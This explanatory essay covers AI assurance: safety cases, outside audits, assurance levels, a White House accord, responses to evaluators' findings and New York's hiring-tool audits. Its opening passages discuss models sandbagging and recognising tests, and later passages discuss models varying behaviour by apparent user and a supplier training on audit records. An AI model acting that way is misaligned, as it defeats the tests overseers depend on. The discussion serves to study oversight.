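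The reviewers also found counterexamples to the first step. In 2012 the trading firm Knight Capital released faulty code that placed more than four million orders in 45 minutes and lost over $460 million. In 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers. Neither incident involved stealth, so ordinary oversight does not always stop people from causing great damage. Knight's loss falls below the reviewers' $1 billion threshold for severe harm, but the damage from CrowdStrike's update was well above it.

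On the second step, the reviewers judged that the tests gave moderate support to the claim that Gemini was bad at the tasks they contained, but only weak support to the claim that it lacked the same abilities in real use. One reason for the weak support was that the case did not rule out sandbagging, where a model deliberately does worse than it can.

AI models increasingly recognise when someone is testing them, so their behaviour under test may not carry over to use. Test results then give weaker support to the sub-claim that rests on them. Suppose a safe model passes a test 95% of the time and a dangerous one passes 10% of the time. If someone initially thought the two equally likely, a pass would make them about 90% sure that the model was safe. Now suppose the dangerous model recognises half of its tests and behaves perfectly in those. It would pass 55% of the time, and a pass would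 leave that person only 63% sure. Repeating the test would add little if the model recognised it every time.

A developer then has to rely more on evidence from ordinary use and on safeguards that work even if the model misbehaves. OpenAI largely does this during research. It says it cannot yet depend on alignment alone at that stage, so it relies mainly on containment and monitoring. But once staff start using a model, it can reach the internet and the company's internal messages and source code, and OpenAI relies more on alignment. Test results therefore become more important when a mistake could do more damage. The hospital's task is easier because its pharmacists can count errors in drafts for real patients.

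The reviewers set out to show that the system was unsafe, and they could not see Google DeepMind's unpublished work. They also judged the safety case as a basis for deployment, without knowing whether the company had used it that way. Some of the gaps they found may therefore be only in what Google DeepMind published. But a customer would have had no more information than the reviewers did.

### The Nimrod disaster

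The main criticism of safety cases is that their writers set out to prove a system is safe, so they tend to look for evidence that it is. *A Methodology for Automating Assurance Case Generation* (2020) attributes this criticism to the safety engineer Nancy Leveson, who wants developers to try to show how a system could become unsafe.

Critics of safety cases usually cite the Nimrod, a British military aircraft. On 2 September 2006, Nimrod XV230 caught fire over Afghanistan after refuelling in the air, and all 14 people on board died. Haddon-Cave (2017), the lawyer who led the official inquiry, recalled in a speech that fuel had leaked onto hot pipes. The manufacturer, BAE Systems, had written a safety case for the aircraft with a team from the Ministry of Defence, and the defence company QinetiQ had been the independent adviser. The safety case took nearly four years and cost more than £400,000,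 according to passages of the inquiry's report quoted in the London Review of Books' *Normalisation of deviance*.

The inquiry's report, *The Nimrod Review* (2009), called the safety case "a lamentable job from start to finish". The case was full of errors and missed the main dangers. The people who worked on it widely assumed that the Nimrod was safe because it had flown for 30 years, so they treated the case as paperwork. *DesCert* (2022) adds that the document distracted from the simple requirement to keep fuel away from anything that could ignite it.

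Haddon-Cave found that a competent safety case would have identified the fire risk and prevented the loss. But if every failure is blamed on a badly written safety case, no accident could ever count against the method. There is also no good evidence that safety cases reduce accidents overall. *Ethical Assurance* (2021) calls the evidence inconclusive, partly because industries write safety cases in such different ways.

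### Making a safety case harder to fool

An obvious remedy is to have somebody independent challenge the case. This can work even when reviewers have little access. In the Google DeepMind review, six people working part-time found problems that the safety case had left unresolved. Independent advice can also fail, as it did when QinetiQ advised on the Nimrod safety case, which still missed the fire risk. An adviser who arrives late, or who wants the next contract, may not look very hard for problems. The hospital could ask a pharmacist from another hospital to review its case, and promise in advance to publish whatever she wrote.

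*Assurance 2.0* tries to make the challenge part of writing the case. Authors record defeaters as they go, and someone may also write a countercase, a full argument that the top claim is false. In the hospital, a sceptical ward sister could argue that harmful errors reach more than 1 patient in 1,000. She would probably start with the night shift, when one nurse may have thirty patients and no time to reread anything. If the pharmacists had planted all 400 errors during the day, she would have found a weakness in the second sub-claim.

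None of this helps if the decision-maker does not understand the case. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) warns that this is becoming more likely as companies hurry releases and AI writes more of the documents, which can look coherent without anyone having thought them through. It proposes that decision-makers show they can explain the case, reason from it, predict with it, challenge it and revise it. For example, the medical director might have to work out, without help, what would happen to the top claim if nurses caught only 80% of errors. The researchers have designed such tests but have not yet tried them on anyone. They also note that frontier model developers do not give customers a safety case for the model itself, so the hospital would have to build its own case around a component it cannot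 examine.

The last safeguard is to agree in advance when to withdraw the case. The Google DeepMind reviewers wanted this because the company was working to improve some of the abilities that its case said Gemini lacked. The hospital could agree to suspend the system whenever staff missed more than a tenth of a month's planted errors, or the developer changed the model. It would then need people who could write discharge sheets without the system. If the hospital had cut those jobs to pay for the software, the medical director would be under great pressure to explain away the missed errors.

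## How does an outside audit work?

A medical director who would have to rehire staff if the drafting system failed is badly placed to judge whether it has failed, and so is the company that sells it. In an outside audit, someone else examines an organisation's claims and practices and reports on them. Auditors can also see private material, such as internal test logs, which the reviewers of Google DeepMind's safety case could not see.

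*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) sets out the most detailed plan for auditing AI companies. It covers the companies that build the most capable models, and mostly describes what audits should become, because few of these companies have had one. Several of its authors work for organisations that test AI models or certify products, so they stand to gain from more audits.

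### From scope to expiry

Suppose the company that makes the hospital's drafting system claims that fewer than 10 in 1,000 of its drafts contain a harmful error, and hires an auditor to check. The company and the auditor first agree on the scope: which versions of the system the auditor will examine, for which risks, and what the audit will leave out. An audit of the version for adult wards could be correct and still mislead buyers about the company, if the company is also trying out a children's version at two other hospitals. Brundage and colleagues call this an abstraction error. They think it is especially likely at AI laboratories, which run many models at once, including internal ones with wider permissions than anything they sell. They therefore want auditors to look at the whole company, including its computing hardware and how it makes decisions.

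The auditor then needs criteria for passing. These can come from the law, published standards or the company's own promises, but there is not yet an agreed, detailed set for the most capable models. The auditor should write down the tests and pass marks before seeing any results, for the same reason that the hospital should fix its sample size in advance. The auditor should also choose what to measure, because the drafting company might count wrong doses but leave out missing warnings.

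The contract must also specify what the auditor can see. With an ordinary customer's account, an auditor can only type requests and read the answers. Deeper access could include incident reports, records of who approved each release, and versions of the model with the safety filters switched off. Much of this material is secret, so the auditor may have to work on the company's premises or inside a sealed computing environment. The company should not keep the auditor's test questions, because it could train the next version of the model on them.

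Auditors need more than documents. In *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*, Krywko quotes Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies. Chiodo thinks a million documents are as useless to an auditor as none, and that auditors mainly need access to people. For example, an auditor might see a release checklist with every box ticked, and learn only from an engineer that somebody fills it in on the morning of the launch.

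Alongside the interviews, the auditor repeats some of the company's own tests to check the reported results, and adds tests the company has never seen. AI models may behave differently depending on who seems to be using them, a difficulty that accountants don't have. In August 2026 the non-profit laboratory Transluce gave models the same tasks while varying who the user appeared to be. When the user appeared to work for an AI laboratory, the answers tended to be more cautious. The effects were small on average, but an auditor who tests a model from a company account may see slightly better behaviour than a nurse would.

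The auditor sends draft findings to the company, which can correct factual mistakes and supply evidence the auditor missed. If the company shows that four of the reported errors came from a version it had already withdrawn, the auditor should correct the count. If the company instead argues that the four errors were not harmful, the auditor can point to the definition they agreed at the start. The final record should include the company's objections and the auditor's answers, and an arbitrator can settle any remaining disputes.

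The company's board and the relevant executives get the full report, and in some cases regulators do too. Other employees and government bodies may get a version with a few details removed. Customers and the public get a summary of the scope, the conclusion and how much confidence the audit supports, and the auditor states that the summary is fair. If the company refused access without a good reason, the auditor should count that against the company.

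An auditor's opinion holds only while the facts behind it stay the same. Brundage and colleagues suggest examining how a company is run once or twice a year, with a new review after each major release or serious incident. Automatic monitoring would cover things that can change overnight, such as a model's standing instructions. If the drafting company replaced the underlying model, the auditor's opinion should lapse until the auditor had reviewed the system again. There is no agreement yet on how large a change should cause an opinion to lapse.

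### The four AI Assurance Levels

Two auditors can both report finding no serious problems, even if one looked for three weeks and the other for three years. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) so that readers can tell such audits apart.

| Level | Duration | Access | Taken on the company's word | Example of a conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | A few weeks to a few months | Several versions of one system, with safety filters on and off; a few internal documents; key staff | Most of what the company says about itself | Three weeks of testing found no evidence that the system can reliably help with new kinds of cyberattack |
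| AAL-2, moderate | Several months or more | Some of the models' inner workings; test logs, safety cases and past incidents; staff from several departments | That the parts examined are typical, and that nobody is trying to deceive the auditor | The company's own test results hold up, and it followed its release rules for this product |
| AAL-3, high | Several years | All models and training data; any process, decision or relevant member of staff | That the monitoring tools work, and that at least one auditor is honest and competent | The company has carried out no undisclosed training above an agreed size |
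| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | All of the above, plus tamper-evident records, hardware samples and surprise inspections | Almost nothing, though unknown flaws in well-studied cryptography could remain | The company is keeping to agreed limits, even allowing for attempts to cheat |

The levels describe how confident an auditor can be in the findings, so an AAL-3 audit could show with high confidence that a company's safeguards are poor. AAL-1 and AAL-2 audits can catch mistakes and carelessness but would probably miss a deliberate lie.

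Suppose a company runs 20 systems, one of which is dangerous. An auditor who picks four at random has an 80% chance of missing it. If the company picks the four, the auditor may have no chance of finding it. Random selection does not help if the company leaves the dangerous system off the list. At AAL-3, auditors would therefore try to account for all the computing power a company uses, because a large hidden training run would leave a gap in the figures.

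In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues judged that only AAL-1 was achievable immediately. They counted a review by METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, of Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by its models among the first examples. They expected AAL-2 to be possible by mid-2026 if companies and auditors invested in standard methods and ways to protect secrets. They thought AAL-3 might be ready in early 2027 and AAL-4 in late 2027, but only if heavy investment started soon. They recommended AAL-1 as a minimum for all developers of the most capable models, and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading ones.

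The cost estimates are just as tentative. An AAL-1 audit might cost $300,000 to $600,000, an AAL-2 audit $1 million or more, and the two highest levels several million dollars a year. A leading AI laboratory could easily afford any of these, but a small developer might struggle to pay for even an AAL-1 audit.

### Who pays the auditor, and who chooses

AI evaluators currently get most of their funding from charitable grants and AI companies. A company that pays for an audit usually also chooses the auditor, so it can hire a different one next year if it dislikes the findings. A contract can forbid any bonus for a good result, but the auditor still has a reason to please the company if it wants to be hired again.

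Auditing rules in other fields often treat a client as a threat to independence once it supplies more than 10% or 15% of a firm's annual fees. AI may have too few large developers for such a threshold to work. A firm that audited six of them for equal fees, and did no other work, would get about 17% of its fees from each.

Some of the best evidence that it matters how auditors are chosen, paid and checked comes from pollution audits. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013) reports a two-year experiment that Esther Duflo and colleagues ran with factories in the Indian state of Gujarat. Auditors whom the factories had chosen and paid systematically reported emissions just below the legal limit, although the true figures were typically higher. For other factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central pool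 and had some of their readings rechecked. These auditors reported much more truthfully. Because the researchers made these changes together, it is hard to say how much of the improvement came from the payment alone.

There is still a reasonable case for letting companies pay for their own audits. They create the risk and profit from it, so it seems fair that they pay instead of taxpayers. They can also start without waiting for a law. Brundage and colleagues doubt that most governments could hire enough experts to audit AI systems themselves, or keep up with the technology. They also worry about giving any single institution so much power over AI. Private auditors have reputations to protect, and companies already pay security testers to break into their systems and report the weaknesses.

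Outside auditors are less like security testers than they seem, because their clients want different things. A company that pays for private security advice wants the truth, since it will suffer if an intruder finds a flaw first, but when it pays for an opinion to show its customers, it mainly wants a favourable one.

Insurers could pay for audits instead, since they lose money if an auditor misses a danger. Other options are a fund run by a regulator, a levy on the whole industry, or payments from customers in high-stakes fields such as medicine. Brundage and colleagues do not recommend any one of these, because there is little evidence about how well they work. Insurers may also be slow to start paying for audits, as some are trying to exclude harm caused by AI from their policies. A levy looks more promising if someone other than the audited company chooses the auditor. The companies would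 still pay, but an auditor would gain much less by pleasing them.

### Publication and personal ties

An auditor who takes no money from a company can still depend on it for access to its models. *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) reports that METR has said it accepts no funding from the leading laboratories. But a laboratory could decline to show METR its next model, and an evaluator that wants to keep its access has a reason to soften its criticism.

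Control over publication gives the company similar power. In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed placing outside evaluators inside AI companies. At Anthropic they would have about as much access as the company's own risk teams, and the right to publish their findings. Anthropic could remove proprietary, legally privileged or security-sensitive material, but could not remove a finding for being unfavourable.

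Lilian Edwards, an emeritus professor of law at Newcastle University, told Krywko that redactions would be "a political and commercial question, not a technical one". Chiodo thinks a company that reserves the right to redact has already failed on safety. That seems too strong, since a report that explained how to get round a model's safeguards would be dangerous to publish in full. But readers need a way to know that a company has not made redactions to hide bad news. The auditor could read the full document and say publicly whether the redactions were reasonable, as METR has done for at least one safety document.

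Edwards and Chiodo also worry that evaluators who work alongside a company's staff will befriend them and become reluctant to criticise them. Such ties already exist. Curi reports that an Anthropic employee recently moved to METR, and that a lead outside investigator of the Hugging Face break-in is married to Paul Christiano, who has joined the board of OpenAI's non-profit foundation. METR said Christiano joined the board after the investigation ended.

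A complete ban on such links would exclude many of the people who know how to test these models, because the field is small and the laboratories employ much of it. As a compromise, Brundage and colleagues suggest making people wait before moving between a company and its auditor, in either direction. Lead auditors could not directly own shares in a company they audit. A recent employee could still help with a narrow technical task if someone else led the audit and the report disclosed the connection.

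### Who checks the auditors

No official body licenses auditors of the most capable AI models. Several evaluation groups founded the AI Evaluator Forum in December 2025. In its first standard, the forum asks evaluators to disclose conflicts of interest and the limits on their access, but it cannot stop a careless firm from selling audits.

Brundage and colleagues want a stronger body, modelled on the one the United States created to oversee financial auditors after the Enron accounting scandal. It would accredit AI auditors, inspect their work (sometimes by having another auditor repeat it), and withdraw accreditation from those whose work was poor. The government would give final approval to its standards. Many of its board members would come from outside the AI and auditing industries, so that neither industry could control it.

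Leaders of Anthropic, Google and OpenAI were considering an industry body to test advanced models before release, according to a CNN report cited in *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (Rubio-Licht, 2026). The idea came from an essay that Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, published in July 2026. He based it on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, through which American brokers regulate themselves under a government agency's supervision. Without similar supervision, AI companies could end up setting the tests they have to pass.

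### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and executives from six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which uses the administration's new name for AI. The companies were Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Elon Musk's SpaceX, which early reports listed as xAI. The two-page document calls for four layers of oversight, according to Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*:

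- Internal controls watch what models can do and whether they behave as intended, in training and in use.
- An internal team checks that those controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
- An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses the controls.
- An independent committee of the company's board receives reports from all of them.

The accord creates no legal duties, though Trump called it morally binding. It gave no dates, but the White House announced deadlines on 3 December, which Stan (2026) lists in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*. By 31 December 2026, each company is to hire an external auditor, form its internal team and announce a timetable for its technical controls. By 31 January 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls and will aim to hold a board committee meeting to review compliance.

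This leaves most of an audit's details open. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, points out that the accord does not define who is qualified to carry one out, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. Stan notes that the auditors have no set deadline. None of the December commitments requires a company to publish the findings. A company could apparently comply by paying for three weeks of testing or three years of full access, and could hire its auditor a month before its standards for the controls exist.

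Even the auditor's job is unclear. The accord calls for the auditor to assess whether a company's controls work. In its December statement, which appears in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, the White House says the companies will hire an auditor "to monitor model safety". These are different tasks, since an auditor could monitor a model's behaviour for months without learning whether anyone in the company was able to stop its release.

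### Critics and defenders of the accord

Some of the accord's critics sell audits. Avani Desai runs Schellman, which audits technology companies and their AI systems. She worries that a firm might help design a company's controls and then judge them, or agree to such a narrow scope that customers mistake a limited finding for approval of the whole system. In *I audit tech companies for a living* (Federal News Network, 2026), Patrick Sullivan of the audit firm A-LIGN says he wants rules that would stop careless auditors from undercutting careful ones.

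Both firms could gain customers if the government required qualifications they already hold. They are still right about the gaps, which Brundage and colleagues described months before the accord existed. But their commercial interest matters in judging the remedy. A rule that favoured established audit firms could exclude the small research groups that know most about testing models. Desai herself says good audits need both kinds of expertise.

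The accord's defenders argue that the companies know the technology best and should work out the details. A White House official told Curi before the signing that the people running the companies "are not 12-year-olds". Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reports that Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, stressed at the White House the need to build public confidence that the technology works as intended, and that the administration is considering whether to give the accord legal force.

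A better argument for a loose agreement is that nobody yet knows how to audit these models well. Strict rules might lock in poor methods, while voluntary audits could show which methods work. This is a good reason not to prescribe particular tests, but a much weaker reason to leave out conflicts of interest, because accountants have had rules about those for decades. Without settling any technical questions, the White House could have asked each company to disclose who its auditor is, what the auditor may examine and what other work the auditor does for it.

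### What a hospital can commission

Brundage and colleagues do not cover organisations that only use AI built by others, but they argue that an audit of such an organisation is fully credible only if someone has also audited the model it relies on. The hospital can't inspect that model, but it can ask its supplier for any existing audit report. Desai suggests that buyers find out who did the audit, whether they had the right expertise, which safeguards they examined and what they left out.

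If there is no report, the hospital could make one a condition of the contract. Smaller suppliers might consider a package offered jointly by the American accountants' institute, the AICPA, and the AI Underwriting Company. It combines SOC 2, a common examination of how a company protects its systems and data, with quarterly technical tests of AI agents. The hospital could learn something about the supplier's security from the results, but not how many harmful errors reach patients on its own wards.

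For that, the hospital could commission a small audit of its own claim. An outside pharmacist could start by testing the hospital pharmacists who checked the original 4,000 sheets. Over a few months, she could slip 60 harmful errors into copies of old sheets without telling them. If they caught all 60, the rule of three would suggest that they miss fewer than 1 in 20 errors of that kind.

She could then recheck 300 of the 4,000 sheets, choosing them at random herself. At twenty minutes each, this would take 100 hours. If she found no harmful errors, she could conclude only that their rate was probably below 1 in 100, which would not confirm the hospital's claim by itself. But the recheck would probably expose a hospital that had rushed its checks and missed errors in several of every hundred sheets. She should also talk to the night nurses about how they read the drafts. If the whole job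 took 150 hours at $200 an hour, it would cost $30,000, a tenth of the lowest estimate for an AAL-1 audit.

Hospitals that use the same drafting system could also share the cost of auditing its supplier. If ten hospitals split the cost of an AAL-1 audit, each would pay $30,000 to $60,000, and the supplier would find it harder to refuse access to ten customers than to one. The hospitals could ask a patients' organisation to choose the auditor, so that the choice isn't made by the supplier or by the managers who bought the system.

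## Do organisations act on what outsiders find?

Suppose the outside pharmacist rechecks the hospital's sheets and finds that the drafting system often leaves out a warning for patients on blood thinners. Her finding protects nobody until the supplier corrects the system or the hospital stops using it for those patients. Researchers have begun to count how often AI companies act on such findings, and New York City has tried legally requiring employers to audit their hiring software.

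### 1,120 findings about AI models

In November 2026 the Belfer Center published *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?* by Stephen Casper and three colleagues. They collected 449 reports that government institutes, academics and evaluation organisations had published on the most capable AI models between March 2023 and August 2026. The reports contained 1,120 separate findings.

Many findings, such as a result showing that a model is harmless, need no response. The researchers therefore kept only adverse findings that were based on evidence, concerned an identifiable model or developer, and described something that would count as a credible hazard under AI companies' own safety frameworks. Of the 211 findings that remained, 179 also met criteria for significant risk that the researchers had set in advance.

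The researchers then looked for each company's response to those 179 findings. To count as a response, a measure had to be specific, such as a change to the model, a new safeguard or a limit on who could use the model. It also had to be proportionate to the risk, and the company had to say publicly that it was responding to that finding. They found no such response for 154 of the 179 findings (86.0%).

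This definition is demanding. If outsiders publish a way round a model's filters, the finding counts as unanswered even if the company blocks it overnight without comment, or fixes it and credits its own staff. A company may have good reasons to keep quiet, since describing a fix can help people attack other models with the same weakness. Companies had also had only about three months to respond to findings from August 2026 when the study came out. So the 86% measures how often companies showed no response, and the share of findings they ignored could be much lower. But the definition doesn't require anyone to check that an announced measure worked, so some of the other 25 problems may remain too.

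Casper also co-wrote the audit plan by Brundage and colleagues, so he already favoured stronger oversight. But even if companies are quietly fixing faults, their silence is bad for trust, because customers can't tell them from companies that did nothing and will probably trust both equally. Secrecy is also a better reason for delaying disclosure than for never disclosing, since a company could usually say in its release notes whose report prompted a fix once it is in place.

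Governments did not make up for organisations' failures to act. The researchers documented policymakers taking up 40 of the 211 adverse findings in some way, and only one case involved binding action.

### What New York requires of hiring software

New York City passed Local Law 144 in 2021, and it took effect in July 2023. Employers that use certain automated tools to choose people for jobs or promotion must have an independent auditor audit them for bias every year, post a summary of the results on their websites, and tell candidates that they use the tools. It was the first law anywhere to require bias audits of this kind of commercial software.

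The main figure in these audits is the impact ratio, which compares how often a tool selects people from different groups. *Bias Audit*, a section of the Rules of the City of New York, gives an example in which a tool screens 1,390 men and sends 667 to the next round, a selection rate of 48.0%. It also screens 1,181 women and sends 555, a rate of 47.0%. A group's impact ratio is its selection rate divided by that of the most selected group, so for women it is

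0.470 / 0.480 = 0.979.

The auditor repeats the calculation for race and ethnicity, and for combinations of these with sex. Here are four of the 14 combinations in the city's example.

| Group | Applicants | Selected | Selection rate | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White men | 412 | 215 | 52.2% | 1.000 |
| White women | 385 | 197 | 51.2% | 0.981 |
| Black men | 226 | 95 | 42.0% | 0.806 |
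| Native American women | 17 | 7 | 41.2% | 0.789 |

US federal agencies generally treat a ratio below 0.8 as evidence that a selection method puts a group at a disadvantage. This four-fifths rule is a rule of thumb and does not settle whether an employer broke the law. Local Law 144 sets no minimum ratio. In another of the city's examples, a tool scores applicants for "culture fit" and white men have a ratio of 0.47. Under that law, the employer could post the figure and keep using the tool, although other discrimination laws would still apply.

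The ratio is unstable for small groups. If the tool had selected one more Native American woman, her group's ratio would have been 0.90 instead of 0.79. An auditor may leave out the ratio for any group that makes up less than 2% of the data, which here would remove the only figure below 0.8. The summary must still give that group's number of applicants and selection rate.

Auditors may also combine data from several employers that use the same tool, and *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (2026) warns that this can hide differences between them. Suppose one employer's tool selects 50 of 100 men and 30 of 100 women, while another's selects 30 of 100 men and 50 of 100 women. At each employer, one sex's selection rate is 0.6 times the other's. Together, the employers select 80 of 200 men and 80 of 200 women, so the ratio in the combined data is 1.0.

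### Employers decide whether the law covers them

The law covers a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule a conclusion reached in another way. Two shops might buy the same software to score applicants for cashier jobs. If the first bases half of its decision on the score and a quarter each on the interview and references, while the second weighs all three equally, only the first needs an audit, even though the software may reject the same people at both. Applicants can't see how either shop weighs the score, and each shop decides for itself whether the law applies.

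*Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024) studied the effect of this discretion. In late 2023, 155 Cornell University students searched the websites of 391 employers as if they were looking for work, spending up to half an hour on each. They found audit reports from 18 employers and notices to candidates from 13. Of the 267 employers with jobs open in New York, 14 had posted an audit report and 12 a notice.

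These low numbers do not show that the other employers broke the law. Some may have used no such software, or still been looking for an auditor. Others may have posted the report where the students couldn't find it, sent their notices by email, or paid for an audit and kept it private. The researchers wrote to the employers, and 23 of the 26 that replied said the law did not apply to them. Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance", because outsiders can count the employers that comply but cannot know how many the law applies to.

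One employer said it used automated tools elsewhere but had stopped using them for jobs in New York. The employer was responding to the law, but the change may not have helped applicants, because nobody has to audit human recruiters for bias.

Discretion probably also affected which results the public saw. Only nine of the 386 impact ratios in the posted reports were below 0.8. The tools may have been fair, but auditors interviewed for a companion study said many, if not most, tools on the market break the four-fifths rule. Several had clients who paid for an audit of a tool that the law covered and then declined to post the results.

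An employer with a bad result has a strong reason to decide that the law does not cover its tool, and its lawyers might well recommend this. The fine is at most $1,500 a day for each violation, or $547,500 a year for a single one, while a low ratio on the company's website could become evidence in a much more expensive discrimination case.

Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing the Audits*, later gathered the 116 published audits they could find up to November 2024. They report that 53% contained at least one ratio below 0.8. This and the earlier result can both be true, because they counted audits instead of individual ratios. An audit can contain more than twenty ratios, some for very small groups, so a fair tool could easily produce one low ratio by chance. Neither figure measures the share of the city's hiring tools that discriminate.

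In 83% of the audits, the sex or race of some applicants was also missing. Gerchick and colleagues calculated how low each ratio could go if all of these applicants belonged to the group in question and the tool had rejected every one. On that extreme assumption, 70% of the ratios could be below 0.8. If these applicants had the same mix of groups as the rest, 28% could still be below 0.8. Some auditors had no real applicants to study and used invented data, sometimes scores from a random number generator.

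The researchers also had difficulty finding out whether anything had improved. They found 25 audit reports from 2023 but a 2024 successor for only 13, although the law requires a new audit each year. Some employers or auditors posted the new report at the old web address, which erased the earlier one. Where reports from both years were available, it was rarely clear from them whether the tool had changed.

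### The state's review of enforcement

The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection relies mainly on complaints to enforce the law. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, called this enforcement "ineffective", according to the law firm DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). When the Comptroller's staff made test calls about hiring tools to the city's 311 helpline, 75% of the calls never reached the department. A rejected applicant would have to suspect the software, realise that the law covered it, and then get through the helpline to the department.

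The department had reviewed 32 companies and found one problem, but the Comptroller's staff reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 potential violations. These involved the rules on auditing and posting, so even perfect enforcement of those rules might have left biased tools in use. The staff also found that the department had not used its own enforcement workbook or consulted the city's technology office.

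The law was still in force in August 2026, when the lawyers Cunningham and Witt (2026) described it as part of a wider push by states and cities to regulate AI in employment. The department has accepted most of the Comptroller's recommendations and promised to route complaints properly, train its staff and, where appropriate, interview companies and have them demonstrate their tools. Demonstrations could help most, because staff would no longer have to accept an employer's account of how it uses a score. WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026) reports that the department has more money and staff under a commissioner who came from the Federal Trade Commission, and expects more aggressive enforcement in general. It is too early to tell whether hiring tools will be a priority.

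### From a finding to a remedy

Auditors have many tools for testing AI systems but far fewer for what comes afterwards. In *Towards AI Accountability Infrastructure*, Ojewale, Steed and colleagues (2024) catalogued 390 AI auditing tools, including software, checklists and databases, and sorted them by the audit stage or stages they serve. They also interviewed 35 people who do or support this work.

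| Stage of the audit | Tools |
|---|---|
| Choosing and managing standards | 184 |
| Measuring how the system performs | 116 |
| Discovering harms | 43 |
| Collecting data independently | 42 |
| Pressing for change | 13 |
| Getting data or model access from the company | 12 |
| Communicating the results | 2 |

*Technical AI Governance in Practice*, a workshop summary of the research, counts over 400 tools and identifies the same gaps in discovering harms, communicating results and pressing for change.

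Counting tools is an indirect way to find what auditors lack, because some of their work, such as writing to a regulator or telephoning a journalist, needs no special software. The researchers also searched mostly in English. The interviews are more persuasive. One auditor from a civil society group complained that companies usually admit only people "willing to say nice things" about the technology. Others struggled to involve the people a system affects, who often know best which harms to look for. An auditor of the hospital's system could measure wrong doses precisely and never learn that patients can't understand the sheets.

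Publicity can push an organisation to act even when it has no duty to respond. Ojewale and colleagues note that early outside audits of facial recognition, by academics, journalists and others, fuelled campaigns that sometimes led to changes in the systems. But publicity works best when the finding is easy to explain and the company's customers care about it, so a warning missing from one hospital's discharge sheets might never make the news.

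### Where a finding creates a duty

Several older industries have rules that require someone to respond to outside findings. The US National Transportation Safety Board investigates plane crashes but cannot order changes. When it sends a recommendation to the Secretary of Transportation, however, the Secretary must by law reply in writing within 90 days and give reasons for any refusal. The Federal Aviation Administration can go further and issue an airworthiness directive, which sets a deadline after which nobody may fly an affected aircraft without the repair.

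If inspectors find serious faults in a drug factory, the US Food and Drug Administration can send the manufacturer a public warning letter, which normally asks for a reply within 15 working days. The agency can then return to check the repairs and, if they are inadequate, seek a court order to stop production.

The board that oversees American financial auditors uses the threat of publicity. When its inspectors criticise an accounting firm's quality controls, the board keeps the criticism private for 12 months and publishes it only if the firm has not dealt with the problem by then.

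| | Published test of an AI model | Local Law 144 | US drug factory inspection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access | The company usually sets the terms | The employer or its supplier provides the data | Inspectors have a legal right to enter |
| Deadline for a response | Usually none | None for correcting bias | Normally 15 working days after a warning letter |
| Re-inspection | If the company allows it | A new audit each year, but no check that bias has fallen | The agency can return to check the repairs |
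| Sanction | Mostly bad publicity | Fines for a missing audit, posting or notice, but not for a bad result | Seizure of products or a court order to stop production |

The Belfer Center researchers compared AI more broadly with food, drugs, energy, transport and finance, and concluded that formal rules for access, response, repair, verification and follow-up could make AI companies respond more consistently. This is plausible, but they did not test it, and those industries differ from AI in more than their rules. For example, inspectors know fairly well what a clean drug factory looks like, but evaluators still disagree about what some AI tests measure.

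Access for outside evaluators lags the most. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) observes that on-site evaluation is common in nuclear power, but most outside evaluators of advanced AI have had no access to a developer's live internal systems. Companies still publish mostly their own evidence. *Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?* traced 519 evaluations cited in 75 system cards and found that 68% were internal.

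Brundage and colleagues point out that companies often update their systems without giving outsiders the access they need to reassess them. An evaluator may therefore know that an old version had a fault but be unable to check whether the current version still has it.

A duty to reply to findings is easier to defend than a duty to obey every one, which would be a mistake because evaluators can be wrong and a company might weaken a useful product to satisfy a bad test. The company would have to say by a fixed date whether it accepts the finding and what it has changed, or explain why it disagrees. The 12 months of privacy that financial auditors get could address the worry about helping attackers, though a shorter period would suit software that millions of people use every day.

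Companies might also avoid being tested, just as New York employers could avoid publishing an audit by deciding that their tools fell outside the law. Lawmakers can reduce this risk by basing coverage on facts that outsiders can check, such as a company's size, instead of how much weight a manager gives to a score. Illinois's SB 315 requires large developers of the most advanced models to hire a third party every year to audit their compliance with the law. The effect of these audits will depend partly on what a company has to do when the auditor finds a breach.

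The hospital could use its contract to require the supplier to answer any safety finding within 15 working days, let the outside pharmacist test the corrected version, and go without payment until the correction passes. If the supplier said it had fixed the missing warnings, the outside pharmacist would need about 300 new drafts for patients on blood thinners, all free of the fault, to show by the rule of three that it now affected fewer than 1 in 100 of them. The hospital has so few of these patients that collecting the drafts would take nearly four months. Until then, a hospital pharmacist would have to read each of these patients' sheets before the patient went home.

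## Can outsiders check a claim without seeing the secrets behind it?

The outside pharmacist could avoid the four-month wait by inventing 300 records of patients on blood thinners and running them through the corrected system. But the system runs on the supplier's servers, so the supplier could read every record. Suppose the system still leaves out the warning for one such patient in five. If the supplier trained it on her 300 records, it might get all of them right. The rule of three would then suggest an error rate below 1 in 100, even though the system still left out the warning for one in five real patients. To keep her records secret, she would have to run the model herself. The supplier would have to give her the model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, and anyone who copied them could use the model without paying.

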